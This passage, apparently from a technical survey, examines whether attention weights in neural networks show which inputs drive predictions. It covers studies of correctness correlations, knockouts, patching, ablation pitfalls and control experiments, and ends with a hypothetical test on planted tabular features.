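| LSTM | 84.4% | −0.73 |
| CNN | 82.6% | −0.72 |
| XLNet | 91.0% | −0.16 (not significant) |

A negative correlation means that more human-like attention went with more correct answers. The correlation was strong for the two older kinds of network and weak for XLNet, the most accurate kind.

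The choice of plots probably affected both results. Sood and colleagues took 16 plots on which most of the LSTMs and CNNs failed and 16 on which most succeeded. Leaving out the plots in between tends to make a correlation look stronger than it would in an ordinary sample. XLNet, by contrast, answered nearly all of the selected questions correctly, so there were hardly any errors with which its attention could correlate.

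The LSTMs' attention was also significantly closer to human gaze than XLNet's, but part of the difference may come from how Sood and colleagues measured attention. For the LSTMs they used attention on words, while for XLNet they took the largest weight in each token's row of the last layer's attention matrix and rescaled the results.

### Why the results differ

Attention mass on the relevant region can correlate with correctness even when sharpness does not. Suppose an image has four regions and a model always puts 0.70 of its attention on one region and 0.10 on each of the others. It favours the relevant region when it answers correctly and an irrelevant one when it answers wrongly. The entropy is the same every time, so it does not correlate with correctness, but the mass on the relevant region is 0.70 for every correct answer and 0.10 for every wrong one. The near-zero correlations in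 Mann and colleagues' study are therefore compatible with the strong link that Liu found for retrieval.

Averaging attention over all heads can hide a link with correct answers that is clear in a few heads. Suppose that in a model with 336 heads, eight retrieval heads cut their attention on the evidence from 0.60 to 0.20 when the model fails. This lowers the average over all heads by less than 0.01. If the other heads shift the average by more than that between trials, it will barely predict failure.

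The choice of layers matters in the same way. The next table shows results from *Seeing but Not Believing* on how well different sets of layers located the evidence, averaged over four collections of questions. The figures are AUCs for telling patches inside the marked box from patches outside it. For the last column, Liu and colleagues used 100 examples to select the best tenth of the layers, and also smoothed the maps.

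| Model | All layers | First half | Second half | Selected and smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Averaged over all layers, the larger Qwen model seems to attend to the evidence only slightly more than chance would predict, though its later layers do so much more clearly. But if a measure ignores where attention falls, selecting heads or layers doesn't make it a good predictor of correctness. Mann and colleagues also tried the heads that contributed most to the output, and the best R² for predicting correctness from their attention features was 0.08.

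The task may make the largest difference. To retrieve a code, the model has to copy tokens from the evidence, so its last step depends directly on where it attends. *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models (2026)* reports a similar pattern. Its detector of correct answers used hidden states for almost every decision, and attention corrected only a small share of the rest. The attention signal responded mainly to passages that contained the answer word for word, so it was only as reliable as the search that supplied them.

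A model that reasons in writing can put information from the input into its reasoning before it answers. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) studied models that counted letters in a sequence by going back over the letters and writing down intermediate counts before the final answer. In the examples traced in the study, the answer then drew partly on those written counts, and its attention to the original letters remained uneven. An analyst who had marked only the original letters as evidence would underestimate how much the answer depended on them, because they also affected it through the written counts.

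In school mathematics problems, correct answers can come with less attention on the original question. Reasoning models often begin by restating the problem. In *Echoes as Anchors* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters attended more to its own restatement in correct solutions and more to the original question in wrong ones. The study compared the first 32 tokens of the answers, so the difference doesn't come from a few unusual tokens. A correct restatement contains the same information as the question, so the model can use it instead.

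The clearest reversal comes from a task in which the marked words can lead the model to answer a different question. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) tested ten language models on prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes whether or not X is true, but the models often checked whether X was true and answered no. In a sample of their written reasoning about false claims, they were right 25% of the time when they checked the facts and 76% when they didn't.

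For false claims, Nguyen and Salim measured the share of attention from the last token of the prompt to the claim, averaged over all heads and layers. This share was higher in all ten models when the answer was *wrong*, and the difference was still significant in nine after they allowed for the length of the claim. The claim is relevant because the question is about it, but the model goes wrong when it evaluates the claim instead of identifying who believes it. When they reduced attention to the claim, accuracy clearly improved in only one of the ten models.

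### What a correlation cannot show

Attention and correctness can be correlated without either affecting the other, for example because both depend on a question's difficulty. Suppose easy questions have an attention mass of 0.60 and an accuracy of 90%, while hard ones have a mass of 0.30 and an accuracy of 50%. Across all questions, higher mass goes with more correct answers. But if mass is unrelated to accuracy within each group, raising it on a hard question might not make a correct answer more likely. In the gaze study, both the human readers and the networks may have responded to how difficult a plot was.

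Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing similar trials. Liu found that, among texts of the same length with the evidence at the same depth, attention mass still predicted the loss better than length did. But those texts still differed in how many sentences contradicted the evidence. A contradicting sentence draws attention away from the evidence and contains another number the model could give as its answer. Liu's data can't show how much of the loss would remain if attention on the evidence stayed high despite the contradictions.

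Attention can also be a result of the answer a model is about to give. If earlier layers have already produced a wrong answer, later heads may attend to tokens that match it. Correcting the attention of those heads would then not fix the answer, even if their attention predicted the error perfectly.

Conversely, a correlation of zero doesn't prove that a model's answers don't depend on the evidence. If every answer depends on the evidence and the model always attends to it equally, attention doesn't vary, so it can't correlate with anything. A threshold like the one in Liu's task has a similar effect if the attention mass stays above it in every trial.

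## Interventions: does the prediction depend on the attended features?

A correlation only suggests that a prediction depends on a feature, but an intervention can test this. Changing the feature's values tests whether the prediction depends on it by any route. Changing the attention weight on the feature tests only one route, so the prediction may stay the same because the information reaches it by another.

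### The dispute of 2019

The two tests of small text models in *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) started a long debate. Most of the models were recurrent networks with one attention layer, which weighted the words' vectors just before the output.

The first test compared attention with two measures of how much the output depends on each word. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word, and leave-one-out measures how much deleting the word changes the output. For each pair of measures, Jain and Wallace calculated Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that both measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. For tasks with two classes, the table gives the result for the first class.

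| Task | Attention and gradient, recurrent model | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent model | Attention and gradient, averaging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Posts about hockey or baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The averaging model processes each word separately before attention, so each attention weight applies to a single word. In the recurrent model, a word's vector also contains information from the rest of the text, which probably explains much of the difference between the models. Gradient and leave-one-out rankings agreed better with each other than with attention, so unreliable measures alone don't explain attention's poor agreement with them.

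A low τ doesn't necessarily mean that attention misses the decisive words, because τ counts every pair of words equally. The average film review in this collection has 179 words, or 15,931 pairs. Suppose attention ranks the two decisive words highest and orders the other 177 at random. Only the 354 pairs that contain one decisive word and one other word are sure to agree, so τ would be about 0.02 on average, even though the top-2 share is perfect.

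In the second test, Jain and Wallace searched for very different attention weights that left the output almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the model attended mainly to "waste". Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. With most of the attention moved to "was", the output was still 0.01, a confident negative. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction. But if the vectors of both words contain the same information about the review, the model can make the prediction from either one.

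Serrano and Smith (2019) instead removed attended items by setting their weights to zero. They found that large weights don't necessarily mark the inputs that matter most to the prediction, according to *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022). Zeroing a word's weight leaves the word in the text, so in a recurrent network its content can still reach the output through its neighbours' vectors.

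Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) disputed Jain and Wallace's experiments and argued that attention can be a faithful explanation in some cases. Much of the disagreement is about which alternative attention weights make a fair comparison. Jain and Wallace searched for new weights one text at a time and kept the rest of the trained model fixed, so no single model produced all of these weights by itself. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) report in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* that Wiegreffe and Pinter found the weights a model had learned much more effective for prediction than weights constructed to imitate its decisions. They add that this finding weakens the case against attention but doesn't show that attention is an explanation.

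Wen and colleagues then measured how much information each word's vector contains about the output. In recurrent models with one common type of attention, the most attended vectors tended to be the most informative. Even in these models, when several attention weights were nearly equal, their rank was a poor guide to which vector was more informative.

Attention weights also have no sign, so they don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the model's confidence in its answer. Liu, Li and colleagues removed the most attended input, which should make the model less confident if that input supported the answer. Often the model became more confident. Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a 70% chance of repaying and attends mostly to a past default. Without the default, the estimate might be 90%. The prediction does depend on the default, but reading the attention as a reason for approval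 would be wrong, because the default lowers the estimate. Plain attention was among the worst of the nine explanation methods compared on this test, and multiplying it by the gradient helped a lot.

A developer can also train a model so that its measured attention on chosen words falls while its predictions still use them.

### Blocking one path at a time

Attention knockout cuts a single path inside a transformer by setting the score between a source token and a receiver to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of that score is zero, so the receiver gets no weight and the other tokens share all the attention.

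In the hand-worked head, stopping the label token from attending to the random column raises income's weight from 0.665 to 0.881 and changes the output from (0.845, 1.159) to (1.119, 0.238). The random column stays in the table, and other tokens can still attend to it.

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, used knockouts on Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that reads a text and chooses one of several written options. Each option has a short name and a one-sentence description. A marker token precedes each option, and the model produces the option's score at that token.

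The researchers moved each name onto another option's description to test whether Laya follows the name or the description. A version they fine-tuned themselves chose the option with the right name and the wrong description in 66.9% of 320 questions. They then blocked different paths from the marker tokens. The table numbers Laya's 28 layers from 0 to 27.

| Marker tokens can't read | Layers | Follows the name after the swap | Accuracy with original names |
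|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | – | 66.9% | 90.3% |
| Their own option's name | 14–17 | 16.2% | 90.0% |
| Their own option's name | all | 3.8% | 90.6% |
| Their own option's description | 14–17 | 86.3% | 88.4% |
| The question | 14–17 | 66.6% | 90.9% |
| The text to classify | all | 64.1% | 90.3% |

Blocking the name in just four layers removed most of the model's reliance on it. Blocking the question in the same layers did almost nothing, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing those layers in general.

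The last row shows that a large attention weight can be misleading. The marker tokens gave the text 24% of their attention in layer 12 and 33% in the final layer, but blocking all of that attention left accuracy unchanged. Laya can't classify a text without its content, so the content must reach the scores by another route, either through the tokens of the names and descriptions or through two further attention layers that come after the 28.

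Khan and colleagues also checked how well attention mass predicts these effects. For 13 windows of four layers, the rank correlation between attention on the option's own name and the effect of blocking it was 0.73. Neighbouring windows share two layers, so there are fewer than 13 independent points, and the researchers call the result suggestive. For the 448 individual heads, the correlation was 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.11.

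The layer and head comparisons used different interventions, so they don't show that attention is a better guide to layers than to heads. Khan and colleagues blocked only the path to the name when testing layers, but when testing heads they replaced each head's entire output with its average, which also removes everything else the head does. The effects of single heads were also small, at most 8.8 percentage points. A fairer comparison would block the path to the name in one head at a time.

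Another result doesn't have this problem. Khan and colleagues trained a second version on examples with changed names, including names moved onto the wrong descriptions. On the full set of 951 questions, this version followed the name in only 10.9% of cases, compared with 58.8% for the first. But the two versions distributed their attention to the names across layers almost identically (rank correlation 0.96). When the researchers blocked the descriptions in models trained like the second version, these models followed the name in 56–58% of cases. The models had still processed the names, but the descriptions had outweighed them.

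### Small weights with large effects

Activation patching replaces information instead of blocking it. The experimenter runs a model on two inputs, copies the internal vector at one position from the first run into the second, and measures how far the second run's output moves towards the first's.

Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, used patching on a small transformer that sorts elliptic curves, a type of equation from number theory, into two classes. The model sees each curve as a list of 128 numbers, *a*₁ to *a*₁₂₈, and is right about 99% of the time. In the table, a patching effect of 1 would mean that copying one position from another curve moves the output all the way to that curve's output.

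| Input | Patching effect | Attention in one first-layer head |
|---|---|---|
| *a*₃₁ | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| *a*₁₃ | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| *a*₇ | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| *a*₄₇ | 0.018 | below 0.01 |
| *a*₁₁ | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

This head gives almost no attention to *a*₃₁, the input with the largest effect, and attends most to an input that has hardly any effect. These weights come from one head of one model, so another head may well attend to *a*₃₁.

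At a coarser level, attention favored the informative positions. Konda trained 50 models, and in 198 of their 200 first-layer heads, prime-numbered positions got more attention than the others. These positions are informative because their values determine the rest. For example, *a*₂₂ is *a*₂ times *a*₁₁.

That rule also complicates the patching test. Nine later numbers in the list are products of *a*₁₁ and another number, but only three are products of *a*₃₁. Patching position 11 leaves those nine unchanged, so it may understate how much the model depends on *a*₁₁. This can't be the whole explanation, since *a*₁₃ has eight such products and still ranks second.

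Konda's analysis of single neurons gives another ranking. Three of the five most useful neurons weight the prime positions almost exactly in proportion to ln(*p*)/*p*. The values at those positions typically grow with √*p*, so by this measure *a*₁₁ should matter about 17% more than *a*₃₁. So when attention and a patching score disagree, it doesn't always mean that attention is wrong.

Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, studied the softmax weights in block attention residuals, a design in which each part of a layer receives a weighted mixture of earlier layers' outputs. These weights describe routing between layers, not attention between features or words, but people can misread them in the same way.

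Javadov tested a model that had to look up a value in a short list. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes tokens separately. Javadov removed one source at a time, rescaled the remaining attention weights to sum to 1, and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer.

| Source | Share, attention part | Cost of removal | Share, feed-forward part | Cost of removal |
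|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |
| Previous block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |

Javadov describes a sharp dissociation between weight and causal importance, which is fair for the size of the effects. The input embedding has a similar share in both parts, but removing it makes the correct answer about 1.1 times less likely in one and 590 times less likely in the other. Share matches the order of the effects better than their size. In both parts, ranking the sources by share gives the same order as ranking them by the effect of removing them, except that the top two swap places. With only four sources, this agreement could easily be chance.

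In *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026), the misleading attention weights are in the late layers of a language model. The researchers compressed a passage into a single learned vector and put it in front of the original text. This lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 61.9% to 40.8%, even though the original text was still in the input. The vector attracted 20–60% of the attention in some layers, which makes it an obvious possible cause of the drop.

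The layers that attended to the vector most were late ones, but blocking it in any one of them barely changed accuracy. The vector might still have had its effect through the other late layers, so Tarasov and colleagues also blocked it in progressively more layers at once. When they started from the last layer, accuracy stayed low until they reached the early layers, but when they started from the first, it recovered after only several layers. This shows that the vector lowered accuracy through the early layers, which attended to it less.

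### What the last layer of TabPFN shows

Hu and Ghelichi's attention ratios come from feature attention in layer 12 of TabPFN v2. Two experiments on the same model are relevant to interpreting these ratios, although neither changes feature attention alone.

Biloš and colleagues made attention over rows uniform in the tenth block. Accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, about the same as always predicting the most common class. With uniform weights, every test row gets the same mixture of training labels, so the model can no longer use this attention to tell test rows apart. The result shows that predictions depend on which training rows the model attends to, but it doesn't show which features made those rows relevant.

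In the other experiment, from *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) replaced whole blocks with an affine map, which multiplies a token's vector by a matrix and adds a constant. They fitted the map to imitate the output of the block it replaced, without using labels. For TabPFN v2, each column position has its own map, so the replacement moves no information between tokens. It removes both feature attention and row attention.

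On eight clinical datasets, replacing any single block except the first lowered AUC by at most 0.043 on average. When layer 12 is the block replaced, the test row's label token has only the information it collected by the end of layer 11, which was nearly enough to maintain the AUC on these datasets.

If the same is true of Hu and Ghelichi's tables, the label token already contained most of the information it needed about the informative features before layer 12. We could then infer little about how much the prediction depends on those features from either the fall in attention mass from 0.94 to 0.40 in that layer or a high attention ratio there. But a loss of 0.043 isn't negligible for a model with an AUC of 0.997, so we can't tell from the clinical results whether the same is true of the planted tables.

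Attention in layer 12 can be nearly dispensable in the full model but still essential in a shortened one. Cannistraci and Vogt also replaced the first eleven blocks with one map and kept only the last block, which lowered AUC by 0.071. In this shortened model, the test row's label token reaches the last block without any information about the row, because it starts as a placeholder and the map can't bring in anything from other tokens. The prediction can therefore depend on the features only through feature attention in the last block.

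The two experiments seem to contradict each other about the tenth block. Making its row attention uniform ruins the predictions, but replacing the entire block with a fitted map does little harm. One likely explanation is that uniform attention passes a misleading signal to the later blocks, while the fitted map gives them vectors close to what they normally receive. Blocks 11 and 12 could also do the tenth block's work, since they have row attention too, and Biloš and colleagues found that a vote based on that attention still tracks the model's predictions. The experiments also used different datasets and different metrics, accuracy in one and AUC in the other.

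Cannistraci and Vogt also seem to have used a different version of TabPFN v2 from the one Hu and Ghelichi tested. For a table with 74 features, the number of parameters in Cannistraci and Vogt's map corresponds to about 39 tokens per row, which suggests the default version, with two features per token.

### Removing the same amount of attention elsewhere

If accuracy falls when an experimenter removes attention from the evidence, losing the evidence may not be the cause, because removing a lot of attention from anything disturbs a model. For the same reason, experimenters learn little from masking the most attended patches of an image unless they also run a comparison.

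Hu, Wang and colleagues made this comparison in *Attend to Evidence* (2026). They trained vision-language models to answer questions about images and penalized attention outside the regions that contain the evidence. The penalty is a version of KL from target in which the target spreads a tenth of its weight evenly over the image, so no part of the image gets a weight near zero. They call the method EASE and compare it with DAPO, which rewards only correct answers.

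On 1,000 new questions, they then removed the answer tokens' attention to the evidence in one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and moved it to the remaining image tokens. As a control, they removed an equal amount of attention from other parts of the image. In a separate test, they masked either the evidence in the image itself or a region of the same size and shape elsewhere.

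| Model and intervention | No intervention | On the evidence | Matched control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASE, attention removed | 82.3% | 74.4% | 80.5% | 6.1 |
| DAPO, attention removed | 79.0% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 2.8 |
| EASE, image masked | 82.3% | 10.9% | 76.1% | 65.2 |
| DAPO, image masked | 79.0% | 19.6% | 73.4% | 53.8 |

The EASE model's performance fell by 7.9 points when it lost attention to the evidence, and by 1.8 points when it lost the same amount of attention elsewhere. This is a good reason to think the model uses its attention to the evidence in this layer, and a better one than a high attention mass, which the training would produce anyway.

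It is less certain whether EASE depends on this attention more than DAPO does. The two gaps differ by 3.3 points, which could be chance if the accuracies came from separate samples, since each gap would then have a standard error of about 1.9 points. The true uncertainty is probably smaller because both models were tested on the same questions under every intervention.

The control isn't perfectly neutral either, because it increases attention to the evidence. If the evidence gets 0.40 of the attention within the image, taking 0.40 away from the other regions and rescaling what remains raises the evidence's share to 0.67. This could help the model and make the gap look larger. The control is also impossible when the evidence has more than half of the attention, because the other regions don't have an equal amount to remove.

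Masking the evidence in the image harms the model's predictions far more than removing one layer's attention to it, because other layers can still use evidence that remains in the image. Hu, Wang and colleagues therefore don't treat this layer's attention as a complete account of how the model uses the image.

Another intervention changed the attention target during training. A model trained to attend to the evidence averaged 81.8 on three benchmarks. A model trained to attend to randomly placed regions averaged 76.2, below the 79.6 of DAPO without any attention target. So the gain came from directing attention to the right places, not just from an extra penalty that concentrates it.

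### Errors in the interventions themselves

A common test of an attention head is ablation, in which the experimenter removes the head's output and measures the loss. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a basic mistake in existing ablation code. A transformer joins the outputs of its heads and then mixes them with a matrix. The code zeroed a slice of the output after the mixing, when each number already contained contributions from several heads.

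For example, suppose head A outputs 1, head B outputs 3, and the matrix turns these into their sum and difference, 4 and −2. Removing head A before the mixing gives 3 and −3. Setting the first number to zero after the mixing gives 0 and −2, which isn't what the layer would produce without A or without B.

In GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, the two methods gave almost unrelated results. Their measured effects had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads.

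Huang also shows that accuracy can hide an ablation's effect. The model got 0% of simple additions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It got 99.5% right on a copying task, where an ablation can greatly reduce the model's confidence without changing its answers. Similarly, an intervention on TabPFN could shrink every predicted probability towards 0.5 without changing the order of the rows, which would leave its AUC of 0.997 in the 512-column table unchanged. The log-probability of the correct answer would reveal the change.

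Even a correct ablation needs to be compared with ablations of other heads and with its effect on other tasks. Huang chose the five most important heads on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for other heads in the same layers. But it also hurt performance on the additions. The effect on copying was larger by 0.14 in the first run and by 0.06 in a larger one, and neither difference was clearly distinguishable from chance. These heads matter for copying, but they may matter just as much for other tasks.

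Removal can also create conditions unlike those in training, such as a sentence with missing words or a head that outputs exactly zero. Liu, Li and colleagues therefore averaged their results over three methods: deleting the input, setting its attention to zero and replacing it with a blank token. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any one method but can hide disagreement between them. In the image test by Hu, Wang and colleagues, masking a region without evidence still lowered the EASE model's score by 6.2 points, which roughly indicates how much harm the masking itself does.

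The result of removing part of a model can depend on what the experimenter puts in its place. When Cannistraci and Vogt dropped many blocks without substituting a fitted map, performance fell to chance level for most of the models. The dropped blocks contributed to the predictions, but a simple map could reproduce most of their effect.

Biloš and colleagues saw something similar when they removed part of the tenth block of TabPFN v2. They used probes, simple classifiers that predict the label from the model's internal vectors. A probe trained on the intact model lost 33 percentage points of accuracy, but a newly trained one lost only about 6, though measured on a smaller set of tables. Most of the information about the label was still there, in a form that the old probe couldn't use. A large drop after ablation therefore doesn't prove that the removed part contained the information.

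Planted tables avoid some of this. A noise column is independent of everything else, so shuffling its values among the rows leaves the table as realistic as before. Shuffling an informative column can still produce combinations that never occur in the data, such as one class's typical income with the other class's typical age. Part of the change in the predictions may then come from these unrealistic rows.

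The opposite error is to miss a component's role because another component can replace it. Suppose two heads both copy income to the label token, and either one is enough for the right prediction. Removing only one changes nothing, so an experimenter who tests one head at a time would conclude that neither matters, although removing both would ruin the prediction. Javadov gives the same caution about the routing results, where a source that seems useless may carry information that other sources can also supply.

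Laya and TabPFN both show signs of such backups. In Laya, the largest effect of a single head was 8.8 points, but blocking the path to the name in all heads of four layers lowered the rate by 50.7 points. In the tenth block of TabPFN v2, removing any one of the six row-attention heads lowered accuracy by at most 3.9 points. If these effects added up, removing all six would lower accuracy by at most 23.4 points, but making their attention uniform lowered it by 38.6. Removing heads and making their attention uniform are different interventions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the heads can partly replace one another.

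Patching can locate information only if it replaces part of a layer and leaves the rest damaged. Biloš and colleagues damaged TabPFN v2 in two ways, then copied in the output of a block from an undamaged run. This fully restored accuracy for each of the three blocks they tried. If the copy included every token, full recovery was guaranteed, because the later blocks receive only the output of the block before them.

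Features can also substitute for each other. In Hu and Ghelichi's tables with transformed columns, shuffling one of the two original features might barely change the predictions, because its exponential still carries nearly the same signal. To test whether TabPFN uses that signal at all, the experimenter would have to shuffle the feature and its transformed versions together, keeping their values matched within each row.

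## Combining the measures into one test

The attention measures and interventions can each mislead in different ways, so using them together makes it easier to find out what went wrong. The procedure below works for any tabular model if the analyst can extract its attention weights and has planted the informative features.

1. State whether the claim is about concentration, location or dependence.
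2. Fix the list of informative features and decide which attention weights to count.
3. Calculate attention mass, attention ratio, ranks and both KL divergences on several tables.
4. Calculate the same measures on controls.
5. Intervene on the features, and then on the attention weights.

A claim about how concentrated attention is needs only KL from uniform and its controls, while a claim about where attention falls needs every step up to step 4. A claim that predictions depend on certain features could be tested by skipping to step 5. Attention is relevant to that claim only if the claim is also about *how* the model uses the features.

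### Choices to make before looking

In a model with 12 layers of six heads, an analyst could report any of the 72 heads or any of the 12 layer averages, which makes 84 options. The choice between counting only test rows and counting all rows doubles that number, and the choice of whether to include the label token doubles it again, to 336. If each option had a 5% chance of looking impressive by luck, about 17 would. The analyst should therefore write down the choices before seeing any results, or make them using tables separate from those used for the reported result.

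*TabOmics* (López-García, Bote-Curiel and colleagues, 2026) gives good reasons for measuring attention in test rows only. Its model handles tables with thousands of biological measurements, and it ranks features by the attention they receive from label tokens in those rows. Label tokens in training rows contain known labels, while those in test rows turn into predictions. Averaging over both would also make the score depend on how the analyst splits the table. Training rows would make up 20% of the average with 50 training and 200 test rows, but half of it with 1,500 of each.

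It also helps to report how much the result depends on the choice of cut-offs and layer. Biloš and colleagues set cut-offs for accepting a simple rule as a description of a model, then shifted two of them by up to 0.05 to see whether their conclusions changed. Readers should also know if attention mass is 0.90 in the chosen layer but 0.20 in the layers on either side.

### What combinations of scores suggest

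| Pattern | Likely meaning | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rank, low mass | The table is wide and the logit gap has stayed steady | The attention ratio at several widths |
| Perfect rank, ratio close to 1 | Attention is almost even, with a tiny lead for the informative features | Whether the lead persists across tables |
| High KL from uniform, low mass | Attention is concentrated on something else, perhaps a sink or a substitute feature | Which tokens get the most attention |
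| High mass, poor mean rank | One informative feature dominates | The weight of each informative feature |
| Good scores even with shuffled labels | Attention follows the columns' values or positions, not their link to the label | The same columns in other positions |
| Good scores, but blocking the attention changes nothing | The model doesn't need the measured attention | Blocking several layers at once |
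| Low mass, but shuffling the features changes the predictions | The information takes a route that the measure leaves out | Earlier layers and other source tokens |

The table omits KL from target because attention mass and KL from uniform already determine it. It is still useful for catching mistakes, because if the three values don't fit the formula that links them, the analyst has probably averaged or rescaled them differently.

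### Controls

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Copies of the model with random weights | The architecture alone produces the score |
| Shuffled training labels | The model attends to the informative columns whatever the labels are |
| Informative columns in other positions | The model favours certain positions |
| Exact copies of some noise columns | The model attends to any columns that resemble each other |
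| Repeated tables, with intervals | One lucky table produced the result |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains why models with random weights are a useful control. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the photographs. Similarly, a simple classifier using the internal activity of a randomly initialised BERT could predict better than chance whether film reviews were positive.

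The number of random copies limits how strong the evidence can be. With *B* copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*B* + 1), which is 0.17 for five copies and 0.048 for 20. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, used five untrained networks and at least 15 trained on other equations as controls. It counted a result only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of the controls.

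Copies of the model with random weights are often easy to beat, because they tend to spread attention almost evenly. Shuffling the labels is a harder control, because it removes only the link between the columns and the label, leaving the trained weights and the columns' values unchanged. This matters for tables from the scikit-learn generator, where the informative columns contain clusters and the noise columns don't. A model that attended to unusual-looking columns would pass every test except this one. Hu and Ghelichi partly removed this link by flipping up to 35% of the labels. With two equally common classes, flipping 50% would have removed it completely.

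The controls have to go through the same steps as the real data. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which sets standards of evidence for claims about models' explanations of themselves, refits its whole analysis on shuffled labels. An analyst who reports the best of 72 heads on real tables should pick the best of the 72 again on the shuffled tables.

Biloš and colleagues used randomly initialised models to check their probes, and a dataset with random labels to check their account of attention between rows. Applying these two controls to attention on planted features is a proposal, not an established practice, and so is duplicating noise columns. Informative columns can be correlated with each other, and a model might attend to them for that reason alone. Duplicated noise columns are also correlated but can't predict the label, so extra attention on them would suggest that correlation alone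 attracts attention.

López-García and colleagues control for position by reordering the columns at random in every repetition, whereas Hu and Ghelichi always put the informative columns first. Biloš and colleagues found that reordering a table's columns could change accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. They also set TabPFN v2's position weights to zero without lowering its accuracy on their benchmark, which is another way to control for position.

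To compute confidence intervals, the analyst should resample whole tables, because rows from the same table share the same columns and so aren't independent. Biloš and colleagues do the equivalent by averaging over seeds within each dataset and then resampling datasets. López-García and colleagues, like Kolberg and colleagues, use five seeds per setting. Even if all five tables favour the same model, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of about 0.06, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

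Training also needs to be repeated for models trained from scratch. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) trained transformers from different random starts and measured how well their feature rankings agreed.

### A hypothetical case

The following case and all its numbers are hypothetical. A bank wants to know whether a model finds two informative columns, A and B, among 62 noise columns, and whether it uses them through attention in layer 9. The bank chose layer 9 using separate tables. For the test, it generates 20 tables, each with its columns in a new random order. It decides in advance to average all six heads of layer 9, use only the label tokens of test rows as sources, exclude attention to the label token and set the floor weight to 10⁻⁶.

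| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels | Random weights | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mass | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Attention ratio, from the mean mass | 27 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Mean rank | 0.5 | 29 | 31 | 31.5 |
| KL from uniform | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0 |
| KL from target | 4.5 | 9.5 | 9.3 | 9.2 |

The 95% interval for attention mass with real labels is 0.42 to 0.52, far above both controls. Perfect ranks with a mass below one half fit the first pattern in the table. With shuffled labels, the KL divergence from uniform is 0.35 while the mass is close to chance, so the model concentrates on a few columns even when none is informative.

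When the bank replaces ten noise columns with copies of ten others, the duplicated columns get only 1.1 times as much attention as the remaining noise. The mass is also about the same wherever A and B are in the table. The claim about location therefore holds for layer 9.

Next, the bank intervenes and records the log loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct label, because AUC can miss changes in confidence.

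| Intervention | AUC | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Shuffle column A among test rows | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Shuffle column B among test rows | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Shuffle A and B together | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| Shuffle the most influential noise column | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Block the label token's attention to A and B in layer 9 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Remove the same amount of attention from noise columns | 0.95 | 0.31 |

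Shuffling either informative column hurts the predictions, so the model uses both. Shuffling them together has to bring AUC down to about 0.50, because no other column contains information about the label. A clearly higher value would mean that the label had leaked into the table.

Blocking attention to A and B in layer 9 raises the log loss by only 0.01 more than the matched control does, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.03. The information may have already reached the label token in earlier layers, or later layers may compensate for the blocked attention.

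The results support the conclusion that, on tables like these, the model's predictions depend on both planted columns and its label token gives them far more attention in layer 9 than it gives noise. They do not establish that the model predicts well because of this layer 9 attention. To test whether attention in several layers carries the information, the bank could block A and B in more layers at once.

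### Permutation importance, SHAP and removing features

The bank shuffled both columns and found that the model uses them. This method, called permutation importance, doesn't require attention weights. The main alternatives are removing features and SHAP. The table compares how much computation each method needs, assuming one shuffle per column.

| Method | What it measures | Model runs for 512 columns |
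|---|---|---|
| Attention measures | Where the model's attention falls | 1 |
| Permutation importance | The loss when a feature's values no longer match their rows | 513 |
| Removing a feature | The loss when the model has to do without it | 513 |
| SHAP | The feature's average effect on predictions as other features come and go | Usually thousands |

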